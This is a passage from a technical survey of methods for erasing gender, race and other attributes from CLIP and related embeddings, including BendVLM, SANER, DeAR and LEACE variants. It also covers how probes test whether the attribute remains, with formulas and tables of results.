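LEACE equalises the averages of the images it was fitted to. New images from the same source will have slightly different averages, and images from another source may differ a lot. An edit fitted to FairFace's close-up portraits is therefore not guaranteed to work on photographs of whole scenes. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly warn that INLP assumes a large training sample from the same distribution as the data it will edit.

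The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole, so gender can be guarded across all the biographies and still be predictable among nurses alone. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore also tried a version of INLP that trains each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

LEACE equalises the average edited CLIP vectors of men and women, but a search system that uses cosine similarity usually scales each vector back to length 1 before comparing it with a query. If the edited vectors of men and women differ in length, this scaling can make the averages unequal again. An operator can avoid the problem by ranking images by their dot products with the query, without rescaling the edited vectors.

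## Adapting the removal to the query, the modality and the context

A fixed projection subtracts the same directions from every embedding. This takes little compute but is too crude for many inputs. The gender direction can vary with context, a search for a teapot needs no gender edit, and a search for "a woman firefighter" needs to keep its gender component. The image and text encoders also have different biases. Several newer methods adapt the edit to some of these differences, but they need more data or training, or make searches slower.

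### Directions for each query

Gerych and colleagues designed BendVLM for search engines, where nobody knows the queries in advance. It edits each query's text embedding in two steps when the query arrives, and leaves the model and the stored image embeddings unchanged.

In the first step, a language model with 7 billion parameters rewrites the query once for each group. "A photo of a nurse" becomes "a photo of a male nurse" and "a photo of a female nurse". BendVLM subtracts the original query's embedding from each rewritten one, which gives directions specific to nurses. To compensate for noise in these directions, it adds the embeddings of general prompts such as "a picture of a man" and "a picture of a woman" to the set. It projects all of these directions out of the query. BendVLM subtracts nothing from the general prompts' embeddings, so this step can remove "person" along with gender,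 as in the four-number example.

The second step uses images, because a query that is equally similar to the words "male" and "female" can still favour photographs of men. The operator supplies reference photographs with gender labels. For each gender, BendVLM averages the embeddings of the 100 photographs most similar to the query. Let $z'$ be the query after the first step, $\mu_F$ and $\mu_M$ the two averages, and $\delta_c=\mu_F-\mu_M$. The aim is the vector closest to $z'$ that has the same average similarity to both sets of photographs. Gerych and colleagues derive a formula for it, which simplifies to

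$$z^*=z'-\frac{\delta_c\cdot z'}{\|\delta_c\|^2}\,\delta_c,$$

scaled back to length 1.

This is also an ordinary projection along the difference between two group averages. LEACE removes the same kind of difference, but calculates it from all the images of each group. BendVLM uses only the images near the query, so the direction changes with the query. That suits search, because users see only the top of a ranking. For attributes with more than two groups, Gerych and colleagues use a numerical solver, although projecting out all the differences between the averages would give the same result.

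A test with hair-colour queries on CelebA shows that the two steps have different effects. The table gives gender MaxSkew and worst-group AUC. Worst-group AUC is the chance that an image with the right hair colour scores higher than one without it, for the gender where that chance is lower.

| Edit | MaxSkew, ViT-B/16 | AUC, ViT-B/16 | MaxSkew, ViT-L/14 | AUC, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.377 | 0.701 | 0.307 | 0.761 |
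| Step 1 only | 0.299 | 0.772 | 0.308 | 0.796 |
| Step 2 only | 0.256 | 0.700 | 0.204 | 0.754 |
| Both steps | 0.191 | 0.772 | 0.132 | 0.802 |

The directions from text account for almost all of the improvement in classification, while the reference images do more to balance the search results. With ViT-L/14, the first step alone did not reduce skew.

BendVLM also did well on the harsher queries, such as "terrorist", on which Chuang's fixed edits were unreliable. With ViT-B/16, it reduced gender MaxSkew on FairFace from 0.338 to 0.080, whereas plain projection had raised it. It reduced race MaxSkew less, from 0.808 to 0.553.

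These tests were favourable to BendVLM because the reference photographs and the searched photographs were two halves of the same dataset. When Gerych and colleagues searched CelebA with reference photographs from FairFace instead, MaxSkew rose from 0.191 to 0.220 with ViT-B/16 and fell slightly with ViT-L/14. This is encouraging, but both datasets consist of portraits. With the vision-language model FLAVA, BendVLM raised MaxSkew for the hair-colour queries from 0.164 to 0.213.

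The reference set also has no labels for occupations, so BendVLM relies on CLIP's own similarities to find nurses. If the set contains few male nurses, most of the 100 nearest men will have other jobs. The second step then equalises the scores of photographs that differ in more than gender.

The evidence on image captions is weaker. Gerych and colleagues picked 20 images with harmful captions and compared the captions before and after the edit. Six became less harmful, three became more harmful and eleven stayed about the same. In a larger test on 1,600 FairFace images, negative sentiment in the captions fell for every racial group. But the researchers had chosen those images because their original captions contained words such as "murder" or "prison", so almost any change would probably have lowered average negative sentiment.

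Each query requires one call to the language model and one search of the reference set. Gerych and colleagues suggest that simple text processing could replace the language model where computing power is scarce, and that CLIP itself could label the reference photographs. Labelling with CLIP would save work, but its errors would then affect the edit.

### Deciding whether a query needs an edit

BendVLM edits every query that doesn't name a group. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, add a test that decides whether to intervene at all. Their system finds the best match $y^*$ for a query $q$ and compares two similarities. It activates the fairness correction if

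$$S(q,y^*)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}S(a,y^*)<0.02,$$

where $S$ is cosine similarity and $A$ is a set of examples of the demographic groups. For a text query, these examples are prompts that describe each group.

Suppose the best image for "a teapot" has a similarity of 0.30 with the query and an average similarity of 0.15 with the group prompts. The difference is 0.15, so the correction is not applied. If the best image for "a smart person" has a similarity of 0.24 with the query and an average of 0.23 with the group prompts, the difference is only 0.01 and the correction is applied.

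The correction itself is much heavier than a projection. For each query, the system retrains the query's encoder for a few steps, then restores the original weights before the next query. Training rewards images that a fixed CLIP model, ViT-L/14, considers good matches. If the gate is active, the system also subtracts a multiple of

$$d_k=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\alpha_{kc}\left(p_c-\frac{1}{C}\right)$$

from the reward of candidate image $k$. Here $C$ is the number of groups, $\alpha_{kc}$ estimates how strongly the image belongs to group $c$, and $p_c$ is the average of those estimates over all candidates. The estimates come from the image's distance to each group's average embedding, so the operator needs a labelled dataset. If 70% of the candidates are men, an image of a man has $d_k=0.2$ and loses reward, while an image of a woman has $d_k=-0.2$ and gains some.

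Han and colleagues compared the gated reward with two simpler ones. The skew scores appear to be for age on UTKFace.

| Reward | MaxSkew | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Good matches only | 0.604 | 70.4% |
| Good matches and balance, for every query | 0.149 | 54.0% |
| Good matches, and balance only when the gate is active | 0.151 | 70.4% |

Correcting every query lowers ImageNet accuracy by 16 points, and the gate avoids that loss with almost no effect on fairness. This is the clearest evidence that edits should be applied selectively.

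However, this is an easy test. The gate activated for 99.9% of UTKFace queries and 99.8% of FACET queries, all of which Han and colleagues counted as needing correction, and for 0.1% of ImageNet queries, none of which they counted as needing it. These results show that the gate can distinguish people from objects, but not that it can distinguish "a doctor" from "a person in a wedding dress", where an imbalance may be appropriate. The formula also has no check for words that name a group, so the gate could activate for "a woman firefighter". In the few FACET failures, the gate made the opposite error and left the correction off because objects or scenery dominated the best match.

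On FACET with ViT-B/16, MaxSkew for gender fell from 0.478 to 0.053, while the three rival methods in the comparison stayed between 0.446 and 0.478. The choice of target explains much of this difference. The scores appear to be measured against equal shares of men and women. Because FACET has a large male majority, a query that ignored gender would then score 0.43. A score of 0.053 means the leading gender has a share of about 53%, and to reach it a system has to take gender into account and favour women. That is a legitimate aim, but it is the opposite of removing gender from the embeddings. Age skew on FACET barely changed, from 0.744 to 0.742.

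The reported accuracy gain also needs explaining, because a fairness correction would not obviously improve ImageNet scores. ViT-B/32's accuracy rose from 63.4% to 69.8% when the larger ViT-L/14 supplied the rewards, but only to 64.2% when ViT-B/32 supplied its own. Most of the gain therefore came from using the larger model. Fairness improved by about the same amount with either reward model.

On one graphics processor, an ordinary CLIP query took 4.5 milliseconds, while the new system took 111 milliseconds with the gate inactive and 467 with it active. Even when the gate is inactive, as in a search for teapots, the system is about 25 times slower than CLIP because it still retrains the encoder to find better matches. An operator could use the same gate to switch an ordinary projection on and off, which would take far less computation, but Han and colleagues do not report testing this.

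### Editing one side or both

Chuang and colleagues edit only the text and argue that this is enough. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* disputes this, attributing much of the accuracy lost by earlier methods to their unequal treatment of images and texts. Even CLIP-clip, which edits both image and text embeddings, deletes the same coordinates from each, although the two encoders have different biases.

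The proposed remedy keeps CLIP fixed and adds a small network that estimates the part of an image or text embedding that carries the attribute. Subtracting this part gives the edited embedding.

One training loss makes the removed parts correspond. For a photograph of a woman and the text "a photo of a female person", the network outputs two attribute parts, $b(x_i)$ and $b(t_i)$. Forcing these to be identical could erase useful differences between images and texts, so the method compares them indirectly. It measures how similar $b(t_i)$ is to each of the $M$ most recent text embeddings and turns the similarities into a probability distribution $p(t_i)$. It does the same for $b(x_i)$ with the $M$ most recent images, which gives $p(x_i)$. The alignment loss is

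$$L_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(t_i)\,\|\,p(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are the same.

A counterfactual loss does most of the removal. Training swaps the attribute word in about half the cases, so that "female" becomes "male". After the edit, the swapped text should match images as the original text did. The network can achieve this only by removing what distinguishes the two words while keeping the rest.

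With ViT-B/16 and training on FairFace, gender MaxSkew fell from 0.218 to 0.080, so the leading gender's share fell from about 62% to 54%. Race skew fell from 0.528 to 0.353, and age skew only from 0.657 to 0.608. Removing gender lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 68.1%. Recall@5 for finding images from text fell from 85.5% to 84.3%, although the paper describes the losses in accuracy and recall as less than one point. With the largest encoder, ViT-H/14, CLIP-clip reduced gender skew just as much.

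Without the alignment loss, ImageNet accuracy was 0.2 points lower for gender and race and 0.4 points lower for age. Text-to-image recall was 0.9 points lower for gender but slightly higher for age and race. Alignment helps, but these differences are too small and mixed for unequal editing to be the main cause of lost accuracy.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that explanation, since a plain projection ranks images the same way whether it edits only the query or both the query and the images. Chuang's calibrated matrix is not exactly a projection, but its results are consistent with this argument. With ViT-B/16, it improved text-to-image Recall@5 from 85.5% to 86.1%, but lowered image-to-text recall from 96.4% to 94.3% and ImageNet accuracy by 3.2 points. In the two tasks that got worse, the model ranks edited texts against one another for the same image, so an edit that changes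 some texts more than others can change the ranking.

### How much to remove, and what a utility bound promises

*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* also edits both sides, but calculates the edit with a formula instead of training a network. As described earlier, it finds the attribute's directions from differences between prompts. It then splits each embedding $e$ into an attribute part along those directions and a neutral part at right angles to them. If $\hat a$ and $\hat n$ are these parts scaled to length 1, the edited embedding is

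$$u=\alpha\,\hat a+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\hat n.$$

The number $\alpha$ is how much of the attribute remains. If the attribute part of $e$ has length $s$, then $\alpha=s$ leaves the embedding unchanged and $\alpha=0$ is a full projection. Reducing $\alpha$ removes more of the attribute but also moves the embedding further from the original. The method measures that movement by $1-u\cdot e$, puts both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1, and chooses the $\alpha$ at which they are equal:

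$$\frac{\alpha}{s}=\frac{1-u\cdot e}{1-\sqrt{1-s^2}}.$$

The exact solution is long, but the ratio $r=\alpha/s$ is nearly constant in practice. When the attribute part is small, the condition reduces to $r=(1-r)^2$, so $r\approx0.38$. When the attribute part is half as long as the whole embedding, $r$ rises only to 0.39. The method is therefore close to a projection that removes 62% of the attribute part and keeps 38%.

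Editing either the text or the image embeddings by this method leaves about 38% of the attribute's contribution to a score, and editing both leaves about 15%. A full projection of the query alone leaves nothing along the chosen directions, so editing both sides is useful mainly because each edit is partial. On CelebA, the benefit of editing both was small. The largest gap in hair-colour recall across groups defined by gender and age fell from 45.0 points to 41.1 with edited texts, 41.7 with edited images and 40.1 with both.

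The paper calls its solution Pareto-optimal, which means that no other edit improves one of the two quantities without making the other worse. The paper's proof shows that this is true of every $\alpha$ from 0 to $s$, including a full projection and no edit at all, so the method differs from these other edits only in its compromise between the two quantities.

Its utility guarantee limits how much the similarity between an image and a text can change. Let $\ell_x$ and $\ell_t$ be the values of $1-u\cdot e$ for the image and the text. Then

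$$|u_x\cdot u_t-x\cdot t|\le\sqrt{2\,\ell_x}+\sqrt{2\,\ell_t}.$$

The proof assumes only that all the vectors have length 1. It shows that two small movements cannot change a dot product by much, so it also applies to other edits, with different values of $\ell_x$ and $\ell_t$. It holds even if the chosen directions don't describe gender accurately.

The bound is also loose. If the attribute part of both embeddings has length 0.2, then $\ell_x$ and $\ell_t$ are about 0.008 and the similarity could change by as much as 0.25. In an example in *DeAR*, the similarities between photographs and "photo of a doctor" are all about 0.24 and differ by less than 0.01, so a change of 0.25 could reorder the results completely. This worst case may never occur, and the method did preserve recall well, but the evidence for that comes from tests rather than from the bound. *A Closed-Form Solution* acknowledges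 that the guarantee covers geometry within the embedding space and not scores such as Recall@K.

Its definition of fairness also covers only similarity to the text embeddings of each group, a limit that BendVLM's second step addresses.

### Training a small add-on

An operator who expects millions of queries may prefer to train a small network once. *SANER* adds such a network after CLIP's text encoder and trains it on 170,624 captions from MS-COCO. The method needs lists of gendered words but no demographic labels for the images.

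Training starts from a caption such as "A woman is eating salad" and produces versions with "woman", "man" and "person". The network adjusts the embedding of the "person" version until it is equally similar to the other two. For two groups, the main loss for a single caption is half the difference between the two similarities. Two further losses apply to the original caption's embedding. One penalises any change to it, and the other keeps it close to the embedding of the matching image.

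SANER's network processes every text, with no gate to exempt explicit queries, but it is trained to leave those that name a gender, such as "A woman is eating salad", nearly unchanged. In *SANER*'s image-generation tests with prompts that named a gender, all the pictures generated with SANER showed the named gender. With Chuang's projection, only 58% did for prompts naming women and 79% for prompts naming men.

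For neutral queries about occupations on FairFace, SANER reduced gender MaxSkew from 0.337 to 0.145, so the leading gender's share fell from about 70% to 58%. Race skew fell from 0.574 to 0.457 and age skew from 1.211 to 1.126. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 65.4% to 65.2%. Like Chuang's edit, SANER does not hide gender in the image embeddings.

DeAR does the opposite and edits only the image embeddings. It learns a matrix $R$ and replaces each image embedding $x$ with $x-Rx$. DeAR first trains a classifier to predict race, gender and age from unedited FairFace embeddings. It then freezes the classifier and trains $R$ to make the classifier's predictions wrong while keeping the edited embeddings close to the originals.

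DeAR tries to make the classifier wrong, but it also penalises confident predictions so that the classifier becomes unsure. Without this penalty, the easiest solution would be to make women's embeddings look male to the classifier and men's look female, which would leave the two groups just as distinct as before.

Even so, DeAR is a poor choice for concealment. The edit multiplies each embedding by $I-R$. Unless this matrix maps some direction to zero, it has an inverse, and a new linear probe can compensate for the edit and predict gender as well as before. DeAR doesn't detect this because its own classifier stays fixed and cannot adjust to the edit. R-LACE avoids the problem by retraining its predictor throughout the search.

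The regression experiment in *DeAR* is weak evidence that a linear map can isolate gender. *DeAR* fits a regression that predicts the difference between the embeddings of "photo of a woman" and "photo of a man" from the difference between a woman's and a man's image embeddings, and reports almost no error on new pairs. But the target is the same for every pair, so a regression with a constant term could fit it perfectly whatever the images showed. A more lasting contribution is PATA, a test set of 4,934 photographs of people in varied settings, with positive and negative captions for each setting. On PATA, SANER reduced gender MaxSkew for occupations from 0.187 to 0.095.

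FairerCLIP, which Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti published in 2024, edits both image and text embeddings with nonlinear functions. *SANER* describes the training as making the new embeddings as statistically independent of the attribute as possible while keeping them informative about a task label, such as hair colour. Nonlinear functions can, in principle, remove patterns that a projection misses, but these functions are specific to the task. Gerych and colleagues point out that a query about a new class requires new training, which rules the method out for open-ended search. *A Closed-Form Solution* reports that FairerCLIP did not reduce the average gender gap in recall on FACET, which was 8.9 points before the edit and 9.2 after, and attributes this to FairerCLIP's training on close-up faces.

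PRISM, published in 2025 by Molahasani and colleagues, needs no demographic labels. It uses a language model to guide a learned projection for zero-shot classification. In the same FACET test, it had the smallest average gap, 8.1 points. A variant, PRISM-mini, skips the training and projects out the whole span of its prompts, so it has the same risk of removing other content as Chuang's plain projection.

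DebiasLens (2026) intervenes earlier, by switching off interpretable units inside the model. Internal edits can also be imprecise, as when removing four attention heads increased bias for "nurse". Any change inside the image encoder also requires recomputing every stored image embedding, while editing finished embeddings requires only the stored vectors.

### What each method needs

A method that changes only the queries is easiest to add to an existing search engine, because the image collection stays as it is. The table compares the methods by what an operator has to supply.

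| Method | Data | Training | Work per input | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BendVLM | Reference images with attribute labels | None | A language-model call and a search of the reference set | Open-ended search where balanced top results matter more than speed |
| Gated adaptation | Labelled images for the group averages | None in advance | About 25 to 104 times the normal query time | Small batches of queries, with equal shares as the target |
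| Joint removal | Labelled face images and matching texts | A small network | One pass through the network per embedding | Collections whose stored images can also change |
| Closed-form method | None | None | Language-model rewrites and a formula | No labels are available and a partial reduction is enough |
| SANER | Image-caption pairs and word lists | A small network | One pass through the network per text | Busy search engines and image generators that must respect explicit queries |
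| DeAR | Labelled face images | One matrix | One matrix multiplication per image | Reducing gender, race and age skew together, without a need for concealment |
| FairerCLIP | Attribute and task labels | Nonlinear functions for both sides | One function evaluation per embedding | A fixed classification task with suitable training images |
| PRISM | None with attribute labels | A projection; none for PRISM-mini | A projection per embedding | A fixed list of classes and no demographic labels |

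## Testing whether the attribute is gone

Edited embeddings can pass one test for gender and fail a stricter one. The easiest test measures how much the embeddings still differ along the removed direction. Fully projecting out that direction always makes this difference zero, so passing shows only that the projection was computed correctly. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed how much such a test can miss.

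### Debiased words still cluster by gender

Gonen and Goldberg examined two sets of debiased word vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues produced the first by projecting out the gender direction. The second, GN-GloVe, came from a training method that pushes gender into the last coordinate so that users can drop it. Gonen and Goldberg measured each word's original lean as its component along "he" minus "she" before debiasing. They took the 500 most male-leaning and the 500 most female-leaning words, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and used a clustering algorithm to split the debiased vectors into two groups without any information about gender. The groups matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words in Bolukbasi's set and 85.6% in GN-GloVe, compared with 99.9% and 100% before debiasing.

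Projection can leave gender recoverable because it changes only one term in the similarity between two words. After the edit, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" because it shares many other features with them. For professions in Bolukbasi's embeddings, the correlation between a word's original gender lean and the number of male-leaning words among its neighbours fell only from 0.747 to 0.606. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 strongly leaning words predicted the lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy in Bolukbasi's embeddings and 96.5% in GN-GloVe.

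The clustering test is fairly easy because it uses the most extreme words. The female-leaning ones include "petite", "mums" and "breastfeeding", which any good set of word vectors would place near each other. The result for professions is harder to dismiss because it covers ordinary words that ought to be neutral. The same is probably true of photographs, since removing one gender direction can leave information about hair, clothing and setting in the embedding.

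### Stricter tests on the same embeddings

He and colleagues ran several stricter tests side by side on image embeddings edited with LEACE. They used CelebA, whose photographs have 40 yes/no labels each, and formed 85 pairs of labels. In each pair, one label was a task that the embeddings should still support, such as recognising a smile, and the other was an attribute to erase, such as high cheekbones. They did this for four image encoders, CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. No person appeared in more than one of the three sets of photographs, which were used to fit LEACE, to train the attackers and for testing.

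The results are in AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If $s$ is a probe's score, $x_+$ a random image with the attribute and $x_-$ a random image without it, then

$$\text{AUROC}=P\bigl[s(x_+)>s(x_-)\bigr]+\tfrac12\,P\bigl[s(x_+)=s(x_-)\bigr].$$

AUROC is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't reward guessing the larger group. If 80% of the people in a collection are men, a probe that always predicts "man" is 80% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5.

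| Test after LEACE | AUROC on CelebA | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the fitting data | 0.5 exactly | The code computes the edit correctly |
| Linear probe on new data | 0.538–0.554 | Linear probes learn little about the attribute from similar images |
| Small neural network on new data | 0.863–0.903 | This kind of network, with this much training data, cannot recover the attribute |
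| Linear probe or network, comparing only images with the same task label | 0.860–0.900 | For these attackers, the embedding adds nothing to what the task label reveals |

Each range spans the four encoders, with each encoder's result averaged over all 85 pairs. The neural network can still recover most of the attribute information, so an operator who used only the linear probes would wrongly conclude that the attribute was gone or nearly gone. In the within-label test, LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the unedited embeddings' advantage over chance.

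These numbers may not hold for demographic attributes in search. Most of the erased attributes are features like earrings or a big nose, which He and colleagues treat as stand-ins for sensitive ones. Gender or age is the erased attribute in only a few of the pairs. They also took CLIP's vectors from before the final linear map into the space that images share with text. A search engine stores the vectors after that map, and LEACE might leave more or less of an attribute in those.

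### Linear probes, on old data and new

After LEACE, the best linear probe on the fitting data gives every image the same score, so every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. This happens whatever the images show, so this test on the fitting data can catch a programming error but can't measure how well the edit works on other photographs. For methods without LEACE's guarantee, such as the coordinate replacement and subspace projection that Zhao and colleagues probed, even a linear probe can still detect much of the attribute.

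On new images, He and colleagues estimate how much a probe can gain from the small remaining difference between the group averages, assuming that both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance. If an operator fits LEACE to $n$ images with $d$ coordinates each, and a share $p$ of the images has the attribute, a linear score aimed exactly at the leftover difference has an AUROC of about

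$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{2\,n\,p(1-p)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 512 coordinates and equal numbers of men and women, this gives 0.63 for 10,000 fitting images and 0.54 for 100,000. Attackers will usually do worse, since they have to estimate the direction from their own data. In the CelebA experiment, each fit used about 93,000 images with 768 coordinates, for which the formula gives 0.55 or more. The measured 0.538 to 0.554 is therefore no more than sampling error could produce, and more fitting data would lower it.

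When an attribute is rare, the guarantee on the fitting data may mean little for new images. If only 1% of 10,000 images have the attribute, the same formula gives an AUROC of 0.95 for 512 coordinates.

### Nonlinear probes

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, measured how well a small neural network could still predict demographic attributes from text embeddings after LEACE. The network identified gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies with 98.6% accuracy, compared with 99.4% before LEACE and 53.5% for always guessing the larger group. Its accuracy at identifying the dialect of tweets, a stand-in for race, fell from 88.0% to 84.5%.

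A weak probe can also fail on unedited embeddings. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested whether patients' race could be predicted from the embeddings of several medical models. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each image the most common label among the images most similar to it, performed close to chance for almost all the models, and a linear probe failed for some of them. A small neural network could still predict race. The failure of one kind of probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, and an audit should show that the same probe succeeds on the unedited embeddings.

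Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method matches the groups' entire distributions, while LEACE matches only their averages. It searches for a projection that makes pairs of embeddings from different groups as similar, on average, as pairs from the same group, using a similarity function sensitive to any difference between the distributions. On the biographies, the strongest settings removed most of the dimensions. With 150 of 768 left, the network's accuracy on gender fell to 55.9%, close to chance, but its accuracy on occupation fell from 80.0% to 65.5%, compared with 79.8% after LEACE.

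In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) use two neural networks instead of projection. One turns each embedding into a new vector, and the other rebuilds the original embedding from that vector and the person's gender. Because the second network receives gender separately, the new vector doesn't need to contain it, and training penalises any statistical dependence between the vector and gender. Simai et al. prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the new vector is fully independent of gender, then no predictor can recover gender from it and the vector keeps all the other information in the embedding.

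Training on a finite sample doesn't guarantee either condition. The proof also assumes that everything else in the embedding is independent of gender, which isn't true of occupation. In a simulation, small violations of this assumption did little damage. On the biographies, Simai and colleagues report that their method balances hiding gender and predicting occupation better than earlier nonlinear methods did. However, the new vectors no longer lie in the space that CLIP's images and texts share, so an image search can't compare a text query with them directly.

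Even if a strong nonlinear probe fails to recover the attribute, the result applies only to the probes tried. A larger network or more labelled examples might still recover it.

### What the task label already reveals

All the probes so far try to predict the attribute across a whole collection, and part of their success may come from a task that the embeddings are supposed to support. Suppose that 40% of the women in a collection are nurses and 10% of the men. Anyone who learns that a person is a nurse can guess that she is a woman without seeing the embedding. He and colleagues call this imputation and calculate how far it can go. If $y$ is the task label, $z$ the attribute and

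$$\beta=P(y=1\mid z=1)-P(y=1\mid z=0),$$

then the label alone gives an AUROC of at most $\tfrac12+\tfrac12|\beta|$. For the nurses, $\beta=0.3$ and the ceiling is 0.65.

An embedding that is useful for recognising nurses has to reveal some information about any attribute correlated with being a nurse. Conditional leakage is what it reveals beyond that, among people with the same task label. To measure it, He and colleagues compute the AUROC for predicting the attribute separately among nurses and among everyone else, then average the two, weighted by the number of pairs compared in each group.

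This step is necessary even if an attacker who sees the embedding does no better than the ceiling. If the attacker exceeds the ceiling, there must be conditional leakage, but there can also be leakage when it doesn't. An attacker may be good at telling men from women among nurses and poor at comparing nurses with other people, and the two can average out in its overall score.

A toy example by He and colleagues shows that a collection-wide test can fail completely. In it, $y$ and $z$ are independent coin flips, and the released embedding is a single number $e=y\text{ XOR }z$, which is 0 when the two are equal and 1 when they differ.

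| Task label $y$ | Attribute $z$ | Released number $e$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

For either value of $e$, half the people have $z=0$ and half have $z=1$, so no probe, linear or not, can predict $z$ from $e$ better than chance. But anyone who also knows $y$ can work out $z$ exactly. The example is extreme, since $e$ alone can't predict $y$ better than chance either. The risk is still practical, because image collections often come with captions or class labels that give an attacker $y$.

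Real text embeddings show the same weakness to a lesser degree. Pont and Garth trained a separate linear probe on the biographies in each occupation. Most erasure methods left high conditional leakage, even at settings where a linear probe over the whole dataset recovered little about gender.

Training a separate probe for each task label is sensible. He and colleagues' linear attacker receives the task label as an extra input, so it has to use the same direction in the embedding for both labels. If the gender direction among nurses is the opposite of the one among other people, that attacker can miss it, but separate probes or a neural network would not.

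### Why one edit cannot pass both tests

A pass on the collection-wide linear test and a pass on the within-label one are incompatible whenever the task and the attribute are associated and the embeddings keep a linear signal for the task. The proof is short. Take any linear score for "nurse", and suppose it leaks nothing about gender within a label. Its average is then some number $g_1$ for nurses and $g_0$ for other people, whether they are men or women. With the shares above, the average over all women is $0.4g_1+0.6g_0$ and the average over all men is $0.1g_1+0.9g_0$. The difference is

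$$0.3\,(g_1-g_0)=\beta\,(g_1-g_0).$$

Linear erasure across the collection requires this difference to be zero. Since $\beta$ isn't zero, $g_1$ must equal $g_0$, so the score can't be used to distinguish nurses from anyone else.

He and colleagues prove a similar result for nonlinear erasure. If an embedding is completely independent of gender, any score that is informative about the task must depend on gender within at least one task label. Better nonlinear methods therefore can't remove the conflict, which corresponds to the familiar conflict in fairness research between applying a label equally often to both groups and making errors equally often in both.

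The example also shows that the edit can disadvantage female nurses. If the unedited score averages 1 for nurses and 0 for others, the simplest way to equalise the overall averages for men and women is to lower every woman's score by 0.3 relative to the men's. Female nurses then average 0.7 and male nurses 1, so the edit has created a gender gap among nurses. Female nurses' lead over men who aren't nurses also shrinks from 1 to 0.7, while male nurses' lead over women who aren't nurses grows from 1 to 1.3.

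He and colleagues turn this into a prediction that an operator can make before editing anything. Suppose the task score is normally distributed with the same spread in every group, and the task AUROC among women alone and among men alone is $A$. After global erasure, a comparison of a female nurse with a man who isn't a nurse has an AUROC of

$$\Phi\bigl((1-\beta)\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\bigr),$$

and the opposite comparison, of a male nurse with a woman who isn't one, has $\Phi\bigl((1+\beta)\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\bigr)$. With $A=0.90$ and $\beta=0.3$, these are 0.82 and 0.95. The gain doesn't make up for the loss, because comparisons of the first kind are more common. If the collection has as many women as men, they make up 48% of all comparisons between a nurse and someone else, while the opposite kind makes up 8%. Overall, the AUROC falls from 0.90 to about 0.86.

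On the CelebA pairs, predictions of the loss from comparisons between groups, made from unedited embeddings, were off by about 0.003 on average and explained 92% to 96% of its variation. That loss was small for most pairs, averaging between 0.011 and 0.014, but it reached 0.031 to 0.039 in the third of pairs with the strongest association. The formula applies to linear classifiers. Small neural networks trained for the task lost far less, about 0.001 on average, because they can use nonlinear task information, just as the attackers can use nonlinear information about the attribute.

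### Erasing within each label

Since the two targets conflict, He and colleagues propose changing the target. *LEACE* removes the covariance between the embeddings and the attribute, and that covariance has three parts:

$$\Sigma_{xz}=(1-q)\,c_0+q\,c_1+q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

Here $q$ is the share of images with task label 1. Among images with label $y$, $c_y$ is the covariance between the embedding and the attribute, $\rho_y$ is the share with the attribute, and $\mu_y$ is the average embedding. In the nurse example, $c_1$ describes how female and male nurses differ, and $c_0$ does the same for everyone else. The last term is nonzero only because nurses have a different average embedding from other people and are more often women.

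LEACE sets the sum to zero by removing a single direction, so it usually leaves some of $c_0$ or $c_1$ behind, even when the task and the attribute are unrelated. Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) removes $c_0$ and $c_1$ separately and leaves the last term alone. It uses the same calculation as LEACE, with $c_0$ and $c_1$ as the columns to erase, so it removes at most two directions and changes the embeddings as little as possible. An operator needs task and attribute labels for every image in the fitting data, but can then apply the edit to new images without labels.

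TC-LEACE is designed to keep whatever the task reveals about the attribute, so it fails a collection-wide linear probe. An auditor who used only that probe would reject TC-LEACE in favour of LEACE.

He and colleagues tested this on their example of a hospital that shares chest X-ray embeddings, using 19,237 images from New Zealand. The attribute to hide is the presence of a chest tube, which is a sign of earlier treatment and not a demographic attribute. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, which is strongly associated with the tube. It appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of the others. The table gives AUROC for embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays.

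| What the classifier or attacker predicts | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear probe's score by 0.176, and TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of that loss with almost the same within-label leakage. LEACE also passes the comparison with the imputation ceiling, because its 0.804 is below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone would give. The last row shows that the embeddings still contain a good deal of information about treatment among patients with the same diagnosis.

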